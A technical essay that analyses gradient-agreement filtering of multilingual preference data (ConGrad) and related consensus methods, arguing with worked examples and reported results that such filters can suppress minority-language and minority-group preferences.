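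The 60/40 split is plausible. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, a general-purpose reward model matched 58.6% of the choices made by people from seven countries, ranging from 51.6% for Mexico to 64.1% for South Africa. The other 41% includes careless labels and reward model errors, so the share that reflects distinctive preferences is probably smaller.

The same paper shows that results depend heavily on which of a group's pairs a developer uses. The researchers fine-tuned the reward model separately for each country and tested it on all of that country's choices and on the distinctive ones alone. Training on all of a country's pairs gave 62.1% agreement overall but only 27.4% on the distinctive choices. Training only on pairs that contradicted the general-purpose model gave 46.9% overall and 63.0% on the distinctive choices. So even without an agreement filter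 or any other country's data in the fine-tuning, a model trained on all of a country's pairs still mostly favored generic preferences over distinctive ones. An agreement filter would shift the training data further toward generic preferences, but the paper did not test one, so it gives no figure for the additional loss.

A quota combined with random selection would instead keep about 20 of the 40 distinctive pairs, leaving the language's mix of preferences roughly as it was. Vysogorets and colleagues found that this kind of combination also worked best for image classes. They explain why with a small theoretical example in which a classifier has to separate two classes, one harder than the other. Removing the most typical points shrank the easier class more, which should have helped the harder one, but the classifier hardly changed. Removing random points in the same proportions did help.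 Selecting by score had changed what the remaining examples of each class looked like, which cancelled the benefit of the better proportions. For preference data, the drawback of random selection is that it keeps as many bad labels as it removes.

People who disagree with others in their own language have no quota. Suppose that in each of the ten languages, one person in ten has the gradient b from the earlier example and the other nine have a. Every language's average is then 0.9a + 0.1b. Because the ten averages are identical, PCGrad finds no conflict and leaves them unchanged. The consensus therefore points in the same direction as 9a + b, and the dissenters score −0.41.

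When the same preferences belonged to a single language, they scored 0.09 and the filter kept half of the pairs. Spread across ten languages, they still make up 10% of the data, but in each language 90 other pairs rank above their 10 and the filter keeps only 50, so it drops all of them. Replacing PCGrad with MGDA would not help, because MGDA would also start from ten identical averages, and protecting the people who hold these preferences would require data that identifies them.

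### When a filter does little harm, or helps

In small samples, noise alone can easily make a minority's average gradient look different from the majority's, and a filter need not harm the minority in that case. Suppose that every pair in two languages has the same underlying gradient, plus noise that is ten times as long and points in an unrelated direction each time. If we averaged the gradients of 40 pairs per language, about as many as a language has in a filtered round of ConGrad, the expected cosine between the two averages would be roughly 0.29. With 4,000 pairs per language, it would be 0.98. The underlying preferences are the same in both cases, so neither language's pairs would score systematically lower, and even a pooled ranking would treat them about equally.

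The filter can help a small language if the noise includes wrong labels. For example, if a language shares the majority's preferences but 20 of its 100 labels are reversed by mistake, its average gradient is only 60% as strong as it would be with clean labels, because a reversed label reverses the gradient. The 20 reversed pairs score lowest, so the filter discards them along with 30 good ones, and the average of the remaining 50 returns to full strength. Smaller languages may well have more such errors, for instance if the model that grades the responses understands those languages less well.

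In *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024) tested an agreement filter on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, where the gradients of small batches had cosines close to zero late in training. They also trained a classifier on random noise, which contains nothing general to learn, and it memorised its training set perfectly while the cosines between batches stayed below 0.04. This suggested that when batches disagree, an update mostly memorises individual examples, so they skipped updates when no two batches agreed closely enough.

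The filter improved accuracy on new images by between 0.2% and 18% across runs, some of which included deliberately mislabelled training images. But each batch contained one image from each of the 100 classes, so no batch represented a group with its own view of the correct labels. Batches could only disagree because of the particular images drawn or because of wrong labels. Batches of preference pairs from different languages may also disagree because the groups that labelled them have different preferences.

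A minority also loses little overall when the shared component is much larger than the distinctive one, because the majority's pairs teach most of what the minority wants. In the earlier case, where ‖d‖² is a tenth of ‖s‖² and the minority supplies 10% of the pairs, the minority's gradient has a cosine of 0.85 with the unfiltered update. If the filter removes all the minority's pairs, the cosine falls only to 0.82.

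Measured gradients suggest that this situation may be common, at least between languages. In the translation models that Wang and colleagues studied, the gradients of many language pairs had positive cosines. Hoang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3-8B and found that agreement also depends on the model. Neither group used preference data.

A cosine computed over the whole model can also hide a sharp conflict in a small part of it. Hoang and colleagues found that conflicts between languages often concentrate in a few layers, usually early or late ones. Suppose two groups' gradients are identical in most layers and exactly opposed in a few that account for a tenth of the squared length. Their overall cosine is 0.8, which looks like broad agreement. If those few layers control tone or politeness, the groups want opposite changes to it, and a filter that removes the smaller group's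 pairs removes all of that group's influence on those layers.

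## What the ConGrad experiments show about minority languages

Li and colleagues tested ConGrad on instruction-following versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B. They trained each model for five rounds on 100 mostly machine-translated prompts in each of ten languages. After every round, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on prompts from the Aya evaluation suite, a multilingual collection of open-ended requests. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4o chose the two models' answers equally often.

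All ten languages had higher win rates with ConGrad than in the same training without it, on both models, so by this measure the filter silenced none of them. But Li and colleagues also published an example of a Chinese preference that they consider legitimate and that the filter flagged for removal, and win rates are poorly suited to detecting that kind of loss.

### Average win rates

The table gives average win rates over the ten languages, in percent. Each filter keeps half of every language's pairs.

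| Pairs kept | Llama, round 5 | Gemma, round 4 | Gemma, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 66.52 | 57.51 | 59.53 |
| Random half | 66.32 | 54.25 | 57.25 |
| Half with the largest reward margins | 70.64 | 67.72 | 61.82 |
| Half closest to the consensus (ConGrad) | 73.22 | 69.22 | 66.36 |
| Half furthest from the consensus | 64.25 | 54.35 | 56.34 |

For Gemma, Li and colleagues cite 69.22% for ConGrad's best round and 59.53% for the best round of unfiltered training. Compared round by round, ConGrad led by 11.7 points in round four and 6.8 in round five. ConGrad's score fell from round four to round five, which they attribute to overfitting.

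Discarding a random half of the data barely lowered Llama's score and lowered Gemma's by two or three points, so ConGrad's gain comes from which pairs it keeps. The reverse filter, which keeps the pairs furthest from the consensus, supports this on Llama, where it did worse than the random half. On Gemma it did about as well as the random half. The pairs that ConGrad rejects therefore still have some training value, and even on Llama a model trained only on such pairs after the first round beat the starting model 64% of the time.

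Li and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with each other during preference training and that ConGrad reduces the interference. The reward-margin filter doesn't compare languages. It keeps the pairs whose two responses get the most different scores from the model itself. Yet on Llama it achieved about 60% of ConGrad's gain, and it was slightly ahead of ConGrad in rounds three and four. Li and colleagues say it works because the models' grading of their own answers is noisy, and a large margin suggests a more reliable label. Some of ConGrad's gain may likewise come from removing bad labels rather than from reducing interference between languages.

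However, the two filters agree on which pairs to keep only slightly more often than two random selections would. In Llama's second round, each filter kept roughly 394 pairs. Li and colleagues report in their preprint that both filters kept 214 of the same pairs, compared with 197 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small. ConGrad evidently selects for something besides the model's confidence, but the experiments do not establish what.

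The best filtering strength also depended on the model. Llama did best when ConGrad kept half of the pairs, although other fractions gave similar results. Gemma did best when the filter kept a quarter. A developer who tuned the filter to maximise this win rate could therefore discard three quarters of every language's preferences.

### Results for each language

The next table shows win rates by language. "Alone" means that Li and colleagues trained a separate model for that language on 1,000 prompts, ten times as many as the language had in joint training.

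| Language | Llama, no filter | Llama, ConGrad | Llama, alone | Gemma, no filter | Gemma, ConGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.98 | 65.16 | 71.26 | 56.85 | 65.35 |
| Chinese | 64.60 | 74.50 | 71.20 | 62.45 | 72.29 |
| English | 54.56 | 57.14 | 55.75 | 58.40 | 63.49 |
| French | 74.50 | 80.50 | 73.76 | 59.05 | 68.75 |
| German | 63.00 | 71.50 | 64.00 | 56.75 | 66.25 |
| Italian | 61.75 | 71.00 | 52.50 | 61.00 | 68.00 |
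| Japanese | 74.00 | 82.00 | 76.50 | 60.50 | 76.00 |
| Korean | 75.00 | 82.25 | 76.00 | 70.00 | 76.25 |
| Portuguese | 66.00 | 75.40 | 59.20 | 59.00 | 66.40 |
| Spanish | 67.82 | 72.75 | 60.64 | 51.25 | 69.50 |

The Llama figures are from the final round. The appendix labels all the Gemma figures as fourth-round results, but the unfiltered ones average 59.53%, which is the fifth-round score, so the Gemma columns are probably from different rounds.

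The win rates show no sign that the six European languages biased the consensus against the other four. On Llama, the filter raised win rates by an average of 6.8 points for the European languages and 6.6 points for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On Gemma, the average gains were 9.5 points for the European languages and 10.0 for the other four.

Arabic is the weakest case. It gained only 1.2 points on Llama and remained six points below the model trained on Arabic alone. The preprint has almost the same result, 64.88% with ConGrad and 71.26% alone. The gap was slightly wider in unfiltered joint training, so the filter did not cause it. The joint model covers nine other languages and was trained on a tenth as many Arabic prompts, and both could contribute to the gap. Training on Arabic alone does not reliably help either, since Gemma trained that way had a win rate of 31%, far worse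 than the starting model. On Llama, six of the ten languages did better alone than in unfiltered joint training, but only Arabic did better alone than with ConGrad.

Differences of a few points in a single language mean little. With 200 to 250 test prompts per language, sampling error alone is about three points, and training adds more variation. ConGrad's Japanese score on Gemma rose from 66.75% in the preprint to 76% in the final version, which compresses gradients differently. There is also only weak evidence that English benefits from the pairs ConGrad discards. English got its highest score on Llama, 60.12%, from the reverse filter, but in the preprint that filter gave English 53.57%, below ConGrad's 57.94%.

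The consistent gains across languages are better evidence, although they are not ten independent results. All the languages share one model, and Li and colleagues mention repeated runs only for the random filter.

### Languages with little or no training data

In another experiment, Li and colleagues added Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak to Llama's ten training languages. Llama's vocabulary has very few tokens for these languages. ConGrad beat unfiltered training in all four.

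| Language | No filter | Reward margin | ConGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 69.50 | 74.25 | 76.50 |
| Lithuanian | 74.25 | 73.00 | 75.50 |
| Slovenian | 74.25 | 74.25 | 81.00 |
| Slovak | 68.00 | 75.75 | 78.75 |

The original ten languages still averaged a 73.2% win rate with ConGrad, so the new languages did not improve by making the original ones worse. These results count against the idea that agreement filters inevitably harm small languages. However, a starting model that is weak in a language is easier to beat, so a high win rate does not mean that the answers were good.

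Each of the four also has a relative in the training set, which Arabic does not. Latvian and Lithuanian are both Baltic languages, and Slovenian and Slovak are both Slavic. In the main experiment every language had 100 prompts, so none was a minority by share of the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that highly unbalanced data and languages with very few resources remain "an open challenge", although they suspect that the problem for such languages lies more in the model's initial training than in preference alignment.

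Li and colleagues also tested three languages that had no preference pairs in training. On Llama, the final win rate rose from 65% without a filter to 73.75% with ConGrad for Hindi, from 66.25% to 71.5% for Russian, and from 69.25% to 72.5% for Vietnamese. The reward-margin filter did slightly better than ConGrad on Vietnamese. On Gemma in round four, ConGrad's gains ranged from 6 points for Russian to almost 17 for Vietnamese.

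These gains show that training on the filtered pairs carries over to other languages. They cannot show that the filter preserves distinctive preferences, because a language with no training pairs can only benefit from what it shares with other languages. On Llama, the three unseen languages gained 5.8 points on average, close to the 6.7 points for the ten training languages. Most of the gain in the training languages therefore plausibly also comes from shared preferences, such as for complete and well-organised answers. ConGrad could strengthen those preferences and weaken the distinctive ones while still raising the win rate.

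### What ConGrad filtered out

Li and colleagues describe two of the pairs that matched the consensus gradient least. The first is a Chinese pair whose prompt asks for a description of a special-occasion dinner. The chosen response describes a traditional family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one describes a Western fantasy banquet with roast beef and gem-encrusted walls. Li and colleagues call the pair "valid data". They think it scores poorly because it teaches a specifically Chinese preference, which is hard to reconcile with the preferences in other languages during joint training.

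The second pair is in English, and its prompt asks for a funny slogan for a new ice cream shop. The chosen response relies on puns such as "Melt your heart". Li and colleagues argue that such puns depend on the sounds of English and act as noise for languages in which they do not work. The filter therefore removes data from the majority language too. But an English speaker who asks for a funny slogan may well want a pun, and that preference seems worth learning even if it does not work in Chinese or German.

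Both examples are what critics of agreement filters would predict. The per-group quota keeps half of the Chinese pairs but doesn't protect the distinctively Chinese ones. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it focuses training on knowledge that transfers between languages. That is reasonable for improving general answer quality with little data, but not for a model that should also answer a Chinese speaker's question about dinner in a way that Chinese speakers like.

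Two chosen examples do not show how common such losses are. Li and colleagues do not report what fraction of the discarded pairs had cultural content, or whether the filter discarded such pairs more often than others. Their explanation of the low scores is also untested. The Chinese pair might score poorly because of its vocabulary or the strangeness of the gem-encrusted banquet. Translating the pair into English and recomputing its score would be one test. If the score stayed low, the content would be the more likely cause.

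Li and colleagues also suggest that the pair opposes a Western-centric consensus "often dominated by English data". But English had the same number of prompts as every other language in this experiment and, in Llama's second round, the fewest pairs, so it did not dominate the preference data. Any English influence on the consensus would more likely come from the model's earlier training or from the prompts, all of which began as English text.

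### What the win rate leaves out

ConGrad raised scores in Chinese by almost ten points on both models. But the tests were unlikely to show whether dropping preference pairs like the one about dumplings made answers about Chinese life more generic.

The test prompts are one reason. A large part of the Aya suite consists of 200 English prompts translated into other languages. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), reviewers started with 500 prompts and excluded those that depended on a particular culture or place. For example, they dropped a question about why American football is called football and kept "Is art useless?" This makes the test a fairer comparison of general writing quality across languages, but it also removes many questions that speakers of different languages would want answered differently.

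The suite also has about 250 prompts per language that volunteers wrote directly in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Portuguese. Li and colleagues do not say which prompts they used for which language, but the Portuguese test probably used the ones volunteers wrote in Portuguese, and the German test probably used translations. Every Portuguese score is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if GPT-4o judged 250 prompts twice each. Every German score is a multiple of 0.25, which fits 200 prompts judged twice.

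If Li and colleagues tested all four of those languages on the volunteers' prompts, the results are weak evidence that the filter helped less with culturally specific requests. On Llama, the four languages gained 5.8 points on average from the filter, compared with 7.3 for the other six. On Gemma, the average gains were 7.7 and 11.0. With so few languages and such noisy scores, these differences could also be due to chance, and the four languages still gained from the filter.

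Another weakness is that GPT-4o decided which answer was better, and no speakers of the ten languages checked its decisions. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), which used a similar judge on the same suite, offers some support for this practice by citing earlier work in which such win rates correlated strongly with human evaluations, in English and in multilingual tests. But the judge could still be poor at assessing the rare answers where cultures differ, because those answers have little effect on the overall correlation.

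Other work gives more reason for doubt. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared language models' judgements of the same material in different languages and found that they varied considerably. Neither larger models nor multilingual training made the judgements more reliable. The study scored answers one at a time and used only openly available models of up to about 70 billion parameters, so it does not directly measure how well GPT-4o compares two answers. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of whether language-model judges can spot cultural errors, cites evidence that judges often default to middling scores in languages with fewer resources. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how researchers have checked their judges. Some of these checks combine all languages into one figure, which would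 hide the difference if a judge worked well in English and badly in Arabic.

Li and colleagues used one benchmark with information about culture, Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test that labels culturally sensitive questions. They used it to check whether preference training damaged the models' general knowledge, and reported only overall accuracy. Llama scored 48.67% before preference training, 48.90% after training with ConGrad and 49.47% after unfiltered training. Gemma's corresponding scores were 38.88%, 39.18% and 40.48%. They could easily have reported the culturally sensitive questions separately, which would have given some evidence about local knowledge, though a multiple-choice test of facts measures little about which answers people prefer.

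The training data limit the conclusions too. The model's English grading instructions don't reward answers for suiting local customs, so the pairs probably contained fewer distinctive preferences than human judgements would, leaving the filter less to remove. Results on synthetic data could therefore understate how much filtering human data would harm minorities. The preprint listed the reliance on synthetic preferences as a limitation, but the final version does not. The limitations it mentions are the errors introduced by gradient compression, the balanced choice of languages, and the fact that ConGrad selects pairs once per round and cannot adjust during training.

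### Evidence from related methods

General scores can rise while local knowledge falls. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured both in the same models. The researchers applied four methods of making a model more consistent across languages to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They tested general knowledge with Global MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, after removing the country names from the BLEnD questions. A model asked in Korean for the emergency number, for instance, would have to infer from the language that the user probably wanted South Korea's.

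All four methods raised the average score for general knowledge and lowered the average score for local knowledge. One of them, an adaptation of DPO, uses preference pairs in which the chosen response is in the language of the prompt and the rejected response is in another language. It raised general knowledge by 1.9 points and lowered local knowledge by 3.4. Han and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance by adjusting the model's internal activations as it answered, which suggests that training had suppressed part of the local knowledge without erasing it.

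None of these methods filters preference pairs by gradient agreement, so the results do not show that ConGrad has the same effect, but they do show why improvement on culturally neutral questions is weak evidence about performance on local ones. Running the same pair of tests on models trained with and without ConGrad would be a more direct check, but Li and colleagues did not report this comparison.

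Later work by Hoang and colleagues challenges the practical case for discarding pairs, which is that PCGrad needs extra memory during training. They avoid most of this extra memory use by resolving conflicts in one block of parameters at a time. Peak memory for Qwen3-8B was 61.3 GB, compared with 60.5 GB for ordinary fine-tuning. Their three methods, one of which is PCGrad, discarded no examples and beat ordinary fine-tuning with language-balanced batches by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the training languages. These experiments trained models to imitate example answers, and Hoang and colleagues leave preference training to future work.

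Hoang and colleagues cite ConGrad but do not test it. *COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) proposes choosing multilingual training data by topic. It describes ConGrad's selection as precise but computationally intensive, and does not compare the two methods experimentally. There appears to be no published independent replication of ConGrad on either synthetic or human preferences.

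## Selecting by agreement among objectives, evaluators and languages

ConGrad measures agreement between gradients from different languages. Other methods look for answers that a model gives in most languages, responses that several automated evaluators rate alike, or changes that benefit most training objectives. What a minority loses depends largely on the subject of the disagreement. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in eleven languages and Sydney in a twelfth, overruling the twelfth answer helps speakers of that language. People share many standards for the quality of a response but may weigh them differently. On questions of value, a majority can overrule people who have made no mistake.

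Researchers have tested these methods on facts, on quality and on trade-offs between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the experiments below compared groups of people who disagree.

### Questions of fact

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, use a majority vote across languages to create preference pairs without needing anyone to supply the correct answers. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question in several languages. Its most common answer becomes the chosen response, and every other answer becomes a rejected one. They translate the chosen response into the language of the rejected one and train on the pairs with DPO.

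The vote was more accurate than the model's answers in any single language. After training on common-sense questions in six languages, Llama3-8B gained 1 point of accuracy in English and 3.4 to 5.5 points in the other five. The winning answer was sometimes false. The method is meant only for questions whose answers do not depend on culture.

A simple vote gives every language equal weight, however poorly the model performs in it. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, warn that most of the models they studied do no better than chance in Swahili and Yoruba, and that near-random answers can corrupt the vote. These answers are most likely to change the result when the vote is close. Suppose twelve languages split 6–5–1 over a question with four options. Two more languages with random answers would overturn the result one time in sixteen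 and produce a tie one time in four. They could not change an 8–4 result.

Liu and colleagues propose a method called direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which takes the model's confidence into account. For two languages, it trains the model towards

new probability of an answer ∝ p · q^β

where p is the model's original probability for the answer in one language, q is its original probability for the translated answer to the translated question, and β sets the influence of the other language. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in English but 0.25 each in Swahili. Multiplying by 0.25 throughout changes nothing, so the English probabilities stay the same and the Swahili ones move to match them. If the model instead gave 0.7 to a different option in Swahili, the two options would tie. A guess therefore has no influence, while confident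 disagreement has as much as confident agreement. This suits factual questions because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy of the answer probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.98 on questions it got wrong and 0.41 on those it got right.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on MMMLU, a general knowledge test, after training in twelve languages. The table shows the change in average non-English accuracy, in percentage points.

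| Model | CALM | DCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −5.0 | +7.6 |

They attribute CALM's weak results to noisy votes from low-resource languages. But they left Swahili and Yoruba out of this comparison, so those two cannot be the cause. Noise from the remaining languages might be the cause, though the experiment does not isolate it.

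A separate experiment used DCO to align English with Swahili. When both languages had equal influence, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Swahili but fell by 4.8 in English, so errors did spread from the weaker language. In the best setting, English influenced the Swahili answers but Swahili barely influenced the English ones, and accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and held steady in English. The model changed its answer to 54% of the Swahili questions and 19% of the English ones.

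For facts, that is a good result for Swahili speakers. On questions of manners or politics, the same setting would make the model's Swahili answers follow its English ones whether or not Swahili speakers agreed with them. Liu and colleagues caution that strict consistency "risks erasing legitimate language-specific and culture-specific variation". It may be possible to treat the two kinds of question differently inside the model. Han and colleagues found that consistency training improved general knowledge but worsened local knowledge, and that the two respond best to adjustments at different layers. A filter that computes one cosine over the whole gradient cannot use that difference.

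### Questions of quality

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, select preference pairs by agreement among four aspects of quality: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each pair in their data has a label for only one aspect. To estimate what the other three labels would have been, they train a small reward model for each aspect and compute

divergence = −(sum of the other three aspects' reward gaps)

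A reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a pair is labelled for honesty. If the gaps on the other three objectives are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is −1.5 and the filter will probably keep the pair. If they are −0.6, −0.9 and 0.3, the divergence is 1.2 and the filter will probably drop it. The divergence leaves out the honesty gap, so it is the same whether the chosen response is slightly or much more honest.

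The divergence comes from DMPO, a training objective that extends DPO to several aspects. DMPO multiplies the usual margin by the number of aspects and adds the divergence, just as ConGrad's loss adds a term for length. A pair that conflicts with the other aspects therefore has less influence but stays in the data. At a margin of zero, the two example pairs would have gradient factors of 0.82 and 0.23, so the conflicting pair would have more than a quarter of the other's influence. The filter instead uses a cutoff, keeping the 30% of pairs with the lowest divergence and training on them with ordinary DPO.

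Zhang and colleagues varied how often the label for a single aspect contradicted the overall judgement of quality. The table gives length-adjusted percentage win rates for Llama3.1-8B against GPT-4.

| Pairs used | 30% in conflict | 10% in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| All, with DPO | 16.44 | 21.14 |
| All, reweighted with DMPO | 20.99 | 24.73 |
| Random 30% | 18.82 | 19.56 |
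| 30% with most agreement | 24.71 | 26.11 |
| 30% with most conflict | 12.50 | 12.31 |

Training on the pairs with the most conflict left the model worse than before, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such data should be discarded. That conclusion depends on how they built the data. Every pair contained the response with the highest average score over the four aspects, so one response was better overall by construction, and a conflicting label usually marked the worse one as chosen. Two groups of people with different values may not have a response that both consider better overall.

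Agreement among aspects also explains only part of the gain. When the researchers replaced the four reward models with a single one that treated conflicts as labelling errors, the filter still scored 21.76% on the data with 30% in conflict, keeping nearly two thirds of the improvement over training on all the data.

This rule disadvantages any aspect that often conflicts with the other three. Honesty could be one, since an honest "I don't know" may look unhelpful. The filter is most likely to remove pairs that teach a model to admit ignorance even when doing so seems unhelpful. It ranks pairs from all four aspects in one pool, with no quota for each, and the main results give overall win rates without separate scores for honesty. DMPO's reweighting would harm such an aspect less. It achieved over half of the filter's improvement at the higher level of conflict and nearly three quarters at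 the lower one.

A stricter rule requires unanimity. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, describe DMAPO, which has three copies of the language model Qwen3-8B score each response from 1 to 10. One scores helpfulness, another factuality and the third conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws in reasoning and can subtract up to 0.15 from all three scores. DMAPO then labels a response as

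- desirable, if the lowest score is at least 7 and the variance of the three scores is below 2.5
- undesirable, if the highest score is at most 4 and the variance is below 2.5

and discards everything else. The variance limit excludes some responses that all three evaluators rate highly. Scores of 7, 10 and 10, for example, have a variance of 3. Without the limit, DMAPO would have accepted about 4,300 of the 54,236 candidate responses from Mistral-7B. With it, DMAPO accepted 1,871, or 3.45%.

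Training on those responses raised Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations graded out of 10, from 7.41 to 7.50. Training on the same number of randomly selected responses lowered it to 7.10, and training on all the candidates lowered it to 7.05. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, DMAPO's answers beat those of SimPO, an established training method, 50% of the time and lost 27% of the time. DMAPO did less well on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 7.85 before the training and 7.80 after it. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to general instructions.

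Mistral's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations, but they also note that mathematical prompts were scarce and that ordinary DPO lowered the score further. If the first explanation is right, the brevity requirement removed answers whose length was useful. It could also remove answers preferred by readers who like detailed explanations. Conciseness is partly a matter of taste, but the rule gives it the same power to exclude an answer as factual accuracy.

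Average scores might not reveal such losses. When Yao and colleagues replaced the evaluators with Llama-3.1-70B, the new selection overlapped with the old by only 71%, yet the MT-Bench score only fell from 7.50 to 7.45. A developer could therefore change a large part of the training data and see almost no difference on the benchmark. All three evaluators are copies of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DMAPO can inherit cultural biases that its evaluators share.

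If the evaluators represented different groups of people, a unanimity rule could treat minorities better than ConGrad's ranking does. In the earlier example, a 10% minority has a distinctive preference that is the opposite of the majority's. Unfiltered training gives the majority's distinctive preference a weight of 0.8, and removing the minority's pairs raises this to 1. Requiring both groups to agree also removes the majority's distinctive pairs, so the weight falls to zero and only the shared preferences remain. The minority no longer gets the opposite of what it wants. But it still loses any preference that the majority is indifferent to, such as correct use of a dialect, because indifferent evaluators would give middling scores and the rule would discard the response.

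### Trade-offs between objectives

Balancing helpfulness against harmlessness is partly a value judgment, even if separate reward models can score each one. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such trade-offs called Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which uses reinforcement learning with one reward model per objective. For each token the model writes, PLC estimates an advantage for every objective, which is positive if the token raises that objective's expected reward and negative if it lowers it. The advantages determine how strongly, and in which direction, each objective's gradient pushes the model.

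When objective k has a negative advantage, PLC adds up the advantages of the others to obtain their surplus:

S = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w‖

The sum covers every objective except k, Aⱼ is the advantage of objective j, wⱼ is its weight, and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of those weights. If S is zero or more, PLC multiplies the negative advantage of k by a mask:

mask = 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

The constant τ controls how sharply the mask falls as the surplus grows. In every other case the mask is 1. PLC then sums the weighted advantages and trains on the total.

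The mask depends on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much objective k loses. Suppose two objectives have equal weight, τ is 0.05, and a token has an advantage of 0.2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. Ordinary weighting gives a total of −1.4, so training discourages the token. PLC's mask is about 0.04, which shrinks the harmlessness penalty so much that the total becomes +0.05. Training then encourages the token, even though its harmlessness loss is fifteen times its helpfulness gain.

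Tan and colleagues justify this leniency as a way to escape points where the objectives' gradients cancel out. Training can stall there even if a better outcome for all the objectives lies further on, and reaching it may require one objective to get worse for a while. They prove that the masked update does not vanish at such a point, and that it improves the weighted total provided that the total curves upwards in the direction favoured by the gaining objectives. The guarantee covers only the total, so an objective that gets worse may never recover. The mask should fade as training settles, but the proof depends on the advantages shrinking towards zero, and Tan and colleagues concede that the mask could stay active for a long time when training is noisy.

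In the main test, PLC scored higher than the closest rival method, GAPO, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on the two objectives, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers out of 10. PLC scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. GAPO, which uses the MGDA approach of seeking an update that helps every objective, scored 5.18 and 8.87. The same training without the mask is the more relevant baseline. Tan and colleagues report that it levelled off at lower rewards, but they do not include it in their table of main results.

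A second test, with humour and helpfulness as the objectives, shows that a total score can hide a drop in the score for one of them. The reward models produced the scores.

| τ | Humour | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 1.77 |

Tan and colleagues report a total of 2.72 at τ = 0.05, but the two scores add up to 2.52. Moving τ from 0.01 to 0.05 halves the helpfulness score but lowers that total by only 6%, because a gain in humour makes up for most of the loss. A developer who looked only at the total could easily miss the drop in helpfulness.

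With two objectives, neither is a fixed minority, because either can have its penalty masked when the other gains. The method would become more one-sided if each objective represented a group of people. Suppose τ is 0.5 and ten groups have equal weight. If nine groups like a response (advantage +1) and the tenth dislikes it (advantage −1), PLC masks the tenth group's objection almost completely, and the total rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If only the tenth group likes the response, PLC masks nothing and the total stays at −0.8. PLC therefore masks only the minority's objections. Larger minorities would lose more. With six groups in favour and four against, masking raises the total from 0.2 to about 0.5.

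## What robust aggregation does to honest minorities

Research in federated learning has proved that when a server defends itself against dishonest clients, it can end up ignoring honest ones too. A rule that can withstand any three bad updates out of ten must also ignore three honest updates whenever the other seven are identical. These results concern clients' updates, so they do not apply directly to filters that judge preference pairs, but both methods assume that an unusual gradient is probably a bad one.

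In this field, a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether because of malice, a software fault or corrupted data. Plain averaging doesn't protect against such clients, because one large enough update can move the average anywhere.

### Four robust aggregators

Suppose that ten clients send updates to a model with a single parameter. Seven send 0 and three send 1, so the average is 0.3. A robust aggregator replaces the average with something less sensitive to extreme values. Many have a tolerance, f̂, which is the number of bad updates they should withstand. Four rules are especially common:

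- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It removes the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f̂ − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients. It outputs the single update with the lowest score.

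With a tolerance of 3, all four rules output 0 in the example. The median is 0 because the middle values are zeros. Trimming removes the three 1s and three of the 0s, which leaves only 0s. The geometric median stays at 0 because moving it towards 1 would bring it closer to three clients but further from seven. Krum selects the update closest to its five nearest neighbours, and every 0 has six others identical to it, so it selects a 0.

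If the three clients had sent a million instead of 1, the average would be 300,000 and all four rules would still output 0. That is useful if the three are attackers, but if they are honest, they lose their influence in the same way.

Large minorities can lose just as completely. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) call such rules "middle-seekers" and give an example in which an odd number of clients each send either +1 or −1 with equal probability. If 51 clients send +1 and 50 send −1, the average is about 0.01, but the two medians and Krum output +1. Their output is always +1 or −1, however many clients take part.

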